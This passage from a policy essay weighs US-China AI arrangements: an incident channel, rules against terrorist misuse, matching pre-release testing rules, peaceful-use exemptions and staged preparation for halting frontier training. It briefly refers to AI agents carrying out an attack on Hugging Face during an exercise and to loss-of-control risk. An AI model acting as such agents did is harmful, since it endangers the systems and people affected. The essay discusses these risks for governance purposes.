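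However, the maritime talks have stopped when relations were bad. China did not attend a scheduled meeting in December 2020. In August 2022 it cancelled the talks, along with other military contacts, because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. They resumed in Hawaii in April 2024. A working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The meeting came days after Washington tightened its chip rules, so the talks can apparently survive a trade dispute, but it is much less certain that they would survive another crisis over Taiwan.

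Emergency lines have failed in similar circumstances. Elmgren and Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and the 2001 collision of two military aircraft near Hainan. The separate Defense Telephone Link requires 48 hours' notice for a call. If someone had requested a call when the Hugging Face attack began, the agents might have finished before the call took place.

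Elmgren and Koh would therefore put the AI channel in civilian agencies and keep it in routine use. As one option, they suggest that the State Department could run the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests companies' models before release. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration. The channel would be voluntary and carry only technical facts. Questions of blame, and attacks clearly ordered by a state, would go elsewhere.

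Leaving out blame makes the channel easier to accept, but in the first hours of a crisis nobody may know whether a state ordered the attack. The maritime comparison is also weaker here because both crews can see a near collision, whereas one government may be the only party that knows its country's AI caused a power cut. Under a voluntary arrangement, that government could stay silent without breaking any rule.

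### Rules limited to shared dangers

A narrow agreement against terrorist misuse would go further than a warning system. The two governments could require developers to protect unreleased models from theft, check who is using their most capable models, and stop models from helping users make pathogens. The agreement would avoid most of the dispute over relative gains.

One precedent is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the United States and China both supported in 2004. It requires every state to adopt laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Each government writes and enforces its own laws, and a UN committee reviews progress and helps arrange assistance. The committee cannot punish a state whose laws are weak.

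The two governments would also need to avoid arguing about who counts as a terrorist. In 2020 Washington removed the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur group that Beijing blames for attacks, from one of its terrorism lists, and Beijing objected. A rule against helping anyone make a dangerous pathogen would avoid that dispute because it would prohibit the act, whoever committed it.

Open-weight models are harder to agree on. An agreement could require companies to check what a model can do before publishing it, but Washington might want to forbid publication at a level of capability that Beijing would still allow. In the newsletter's summary, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University says China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk rules that the United States defines alone. She supports cooperation against cyberattacks, fraud and loss of control, but warns against using AI security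 to justify restricting open-source models or scientific exchange.

Xiao Qian, whose centre at Tsinghua hosts the unofficial talks with Brookings, favours similarly narrow work, including parallel exercises in which each side practises responding to an AI emergency. These exercises would let officials test the definitions without revealing a model's weights. They could still expose how slowly a government responds, so early ones would probably use invented companies and networks.

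### Matching national rules

Washington and Beijing could also adopt similar rules under their own laws, without a treaty or common inspectors. Abiri proposes that the dialogue next address what developers must do before releasing a system. For example, each government might require a test for dangerous cyber abilities and publish the requirement for the other to see.

A rule in each country requiring domestic tests before a model's release would avoid the objection to foreign inspectors. Beijing could justify the tests on grounds of social stability, and Washington on grounds of national security. China is closer to having such a rule because its Cyberspace Administration oversees security assessments before models reach the public. China's 2025 national emergency plan also lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, federal testing before release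 is voluntary. Washington would have to change more, which may be why Trump would prefer to exchange testing methods without changing the law.

Governments have limited nuclear weapons without sharing the same aims. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises for the Soviet Union eight days later. They signed no treaty and arranged no inspections. Both sides withdrew thousands of weapons, although American officials later said that Russia had not kept all its promises.

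The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal halt to nuclear testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Other countries soon knew because large explosions are hard to hide, whereas a company that skipped a required AI test might leave no outward sign.

Matching rules would therefore work best for models that the public can use, since each country's experts could test the other's products. They would work poorly for models still inside a laboratory. The Hugging Face attack happened during an exercise, so a rule covering only public releases would not have prevented it.

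### Peaceful use and shared benefits

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections and keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. An AI agreement could similarly protect the use of AI in medicine, education and ordinary industry while limiting the most dangerous training. That would suit China's plan to spread AI through its economy and let American companies keep selling most of their products.

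Peaceful and military uses have been hard to separate even for nuclear technology. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and India described the explosion itself as peaceful. Iran has said its enrichment programme is civilian while enriching uranium to 60%, far above the 3–5% that most power reactors use and much closer to the roughly 90% typical of weapons. Inspectors could at least measure the enrichment level, whereas no comparable measurement separates peaceful from dangerous AI.

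An agreement could avoid this problem by exempting activities instead of purposes, as Scher and colleagues do for small training runs and the use of existing models. Inspectors would then have to judge fewer motives. But a company with a valuable medical project above the limit would have to wait or shrink it, and its government would probably press for an exception.

**Shared benefits** could make limits fairer. In the earlier payoff example, a limit on open release was worth 4 to the United States and 2 to China. If Washington gave China access to American technology, and this lowered the American payoff by 1 and raised China's by 1, each would end up with 3 and have equal reason to keep the agreement. Poorer countries could receive computing time or training in return for refusing to host prohibited runs.

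The 1994 Agreed Framework with North Korea shows how such exchanges can fail. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for a promise of two power reactors and 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year. International inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. By 2002 the reactors were far behind schedule, and the deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea that year of secretly enriching uranium. The freeze delayed one route to a bomb, but each side was left believing that the other had cheated.

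Washington could reduce that risk by renting computing power to Chinese companies instead of selling them chips, because it could stop the service after a violation. But its November 2026 rule restricts large-scale rentals, and China would dislike depending on a service that Americans could switch off. Chips may also be a weaker inducement than they were. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 as they tried to build their own alternatives.

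### Preparing a halt in stages

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants a much larger agreement, but its researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher have also considered how governments could prepare for one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes that governments first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional ability to restrict dangerous AI across borders, and later use it to halt frontier development.

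Governments that disagree about the danger could still support the first steps. Beijing and Washington might begin by counting large groups of chips, then test monitoring equipment at a few data centres, and only later decide whether to limit training. Each would only have to think that it might someday want the ability to stop, even if it does not accept today that superintelligence could cause extinction.

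The later draft by Scher and colleagues would instead ban large training runs from the start. A slower sequence would let each side check the other before giving anything up, but the dangerous work would continue in the meantime. At the recent rate of growth, the largest training runs would use 16 to 25 times as much compute after two years of preparation as they did at the start.

An agreement carried out in stages can also fail at the end. Suppose the United States gives China benefits worth 100 in ten equal steps, each in return for wider inspections. If China quits early, the United States loses at most the 10 from one step. But after the tenth step China has no more benefits to wait for, so it has less reason to keep admitting inspectors. The agreement would need continuing benefits, such as regular supplies of new chips, or a final step small enough that neither side would break the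 agreement for it.

The sides may also disagree about whether a stage is complete. If inspectors accounted for 95% of the chips they expected to find in China, Beijing could demand the promised benefits while Washington held them back over the missing 5%. Negotiators would have to set the acceptable margin of error before the counting began.

### Would small agreements make things worse?

Critics can argue that narrow agreements do not address the main danger. Governments would use an incident channel only after an accident has begun, and a rule against terrorists does not stop a government from training a system it cannot control. Some American politicians want far more, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, who has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, VOA reported. Governments that can point to a dialogue may feel less pressure to accept such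 demanding restrictions.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. If so, there is a practical case for small agreements, because rejecting a hotline would not produce a ban. But that case holds only as long as nobody mistakes these agreements for protection against the larger danger, and a government that wants to avoid limits has an incentive to encourage that mistake.

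Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that any limits the United States proposes on AI are meant to preserve its lead. Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, says American laboratories must stay ahead because their lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A China Daily editorial of 12 November accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. Four days later, Washington tightened its chip rules again.

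Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", The Korea Times reported. The United States could say this whatever its aims, so the assurance should persuade Beijing very little. Equal duties would be more convincing. If each side had to report the same kinds of incident through a common channel, China would receive as much information as it gave up, and Chinese officials could see within months whether American reports were arriving.

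Washington has the opposite worry, that China could use talks to gain time or concessions. McGuire says China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A long negotiation would help it do so if American companies slowed down while they waited. Elmgren and Koh also warn that China has demanded concessions before joining earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both governments to see about the same level of risk, because neither can then ask for something in return for taking part.

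The dialogue so far does not require American companies to stop or slow their work, so the complaint about delay is a weak objection to it. It would be a stronger objection to a staged plan that began with a pause. Washington could answer it by setting a deadline for each stage and allowing training to resume if China missed one.

### Which arrangements could grow into enforcement?

Some agreements of this kind have lasted for decades without becoming stricter. The American and Soviet navies agreed in 1972 on rules to prevent incidents at sea, and their officers reviewed the rules every year for the rest of the Cold War. The two governments never added a court or penalties. An AI dialogue modelled on the maritime talks might likewise never do more than let officials exchange information.

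Communication channels can still become useful parts of a stronger system. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to exchange messages. The centres then gave both governments a reliable way to send the notifications that their arms control treaties required, though the centres did not create the treaties themselves. Elmgren and Koh suggest building an AI channel on the State Department's experience with its centre.

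| Arrangement | What it could give an enforcement body | What governments would still have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Incident dialogue | Common definitions, trained contacts and a record of alerts | A duty to report and the right to check reports |
| Rules against terrorist misuse | Tests and security standards for dangerous models | Authority over what governments themselves do |
| Matching national rules | Regulators with legal power over companies | Outside review of those regulators |
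| Peaceful-use exemptions and benefits | Reasons to join and something to withhold after a violation | Clear limits and inspections |
| Staged preparation | Chip counts and tested monitoring | A binding limit, findings and penalties |

Matching national rules look like the most realistic starting point. An international body cannot easily search every Chinese or American company, but it could review whether each regulator had done its job. Trager and colleagues propose a certification scheme that would work roughly this way. Staged preparation could go further, because it would give inspectors equipment and access that national laws do not provide. It is also more likely to stop partway, when the next step is to move from counting chips to limiting what people do with them.

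The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) grew in stages. Governments founded it in 1957, mainly to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted its assistance to military use. After the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, inspections expanded to cover all declared nuclear material in most member states. In 1997, after inspectors missed much of Iraq's secret programme, the agency's board approved a stronger agreement that gave inspectors wider access in countries that accepted it. Nearly all this growth applied to states without nuclear weapons, while the United States and China still let the IAEA inspect only civilian sites they choose to offer.
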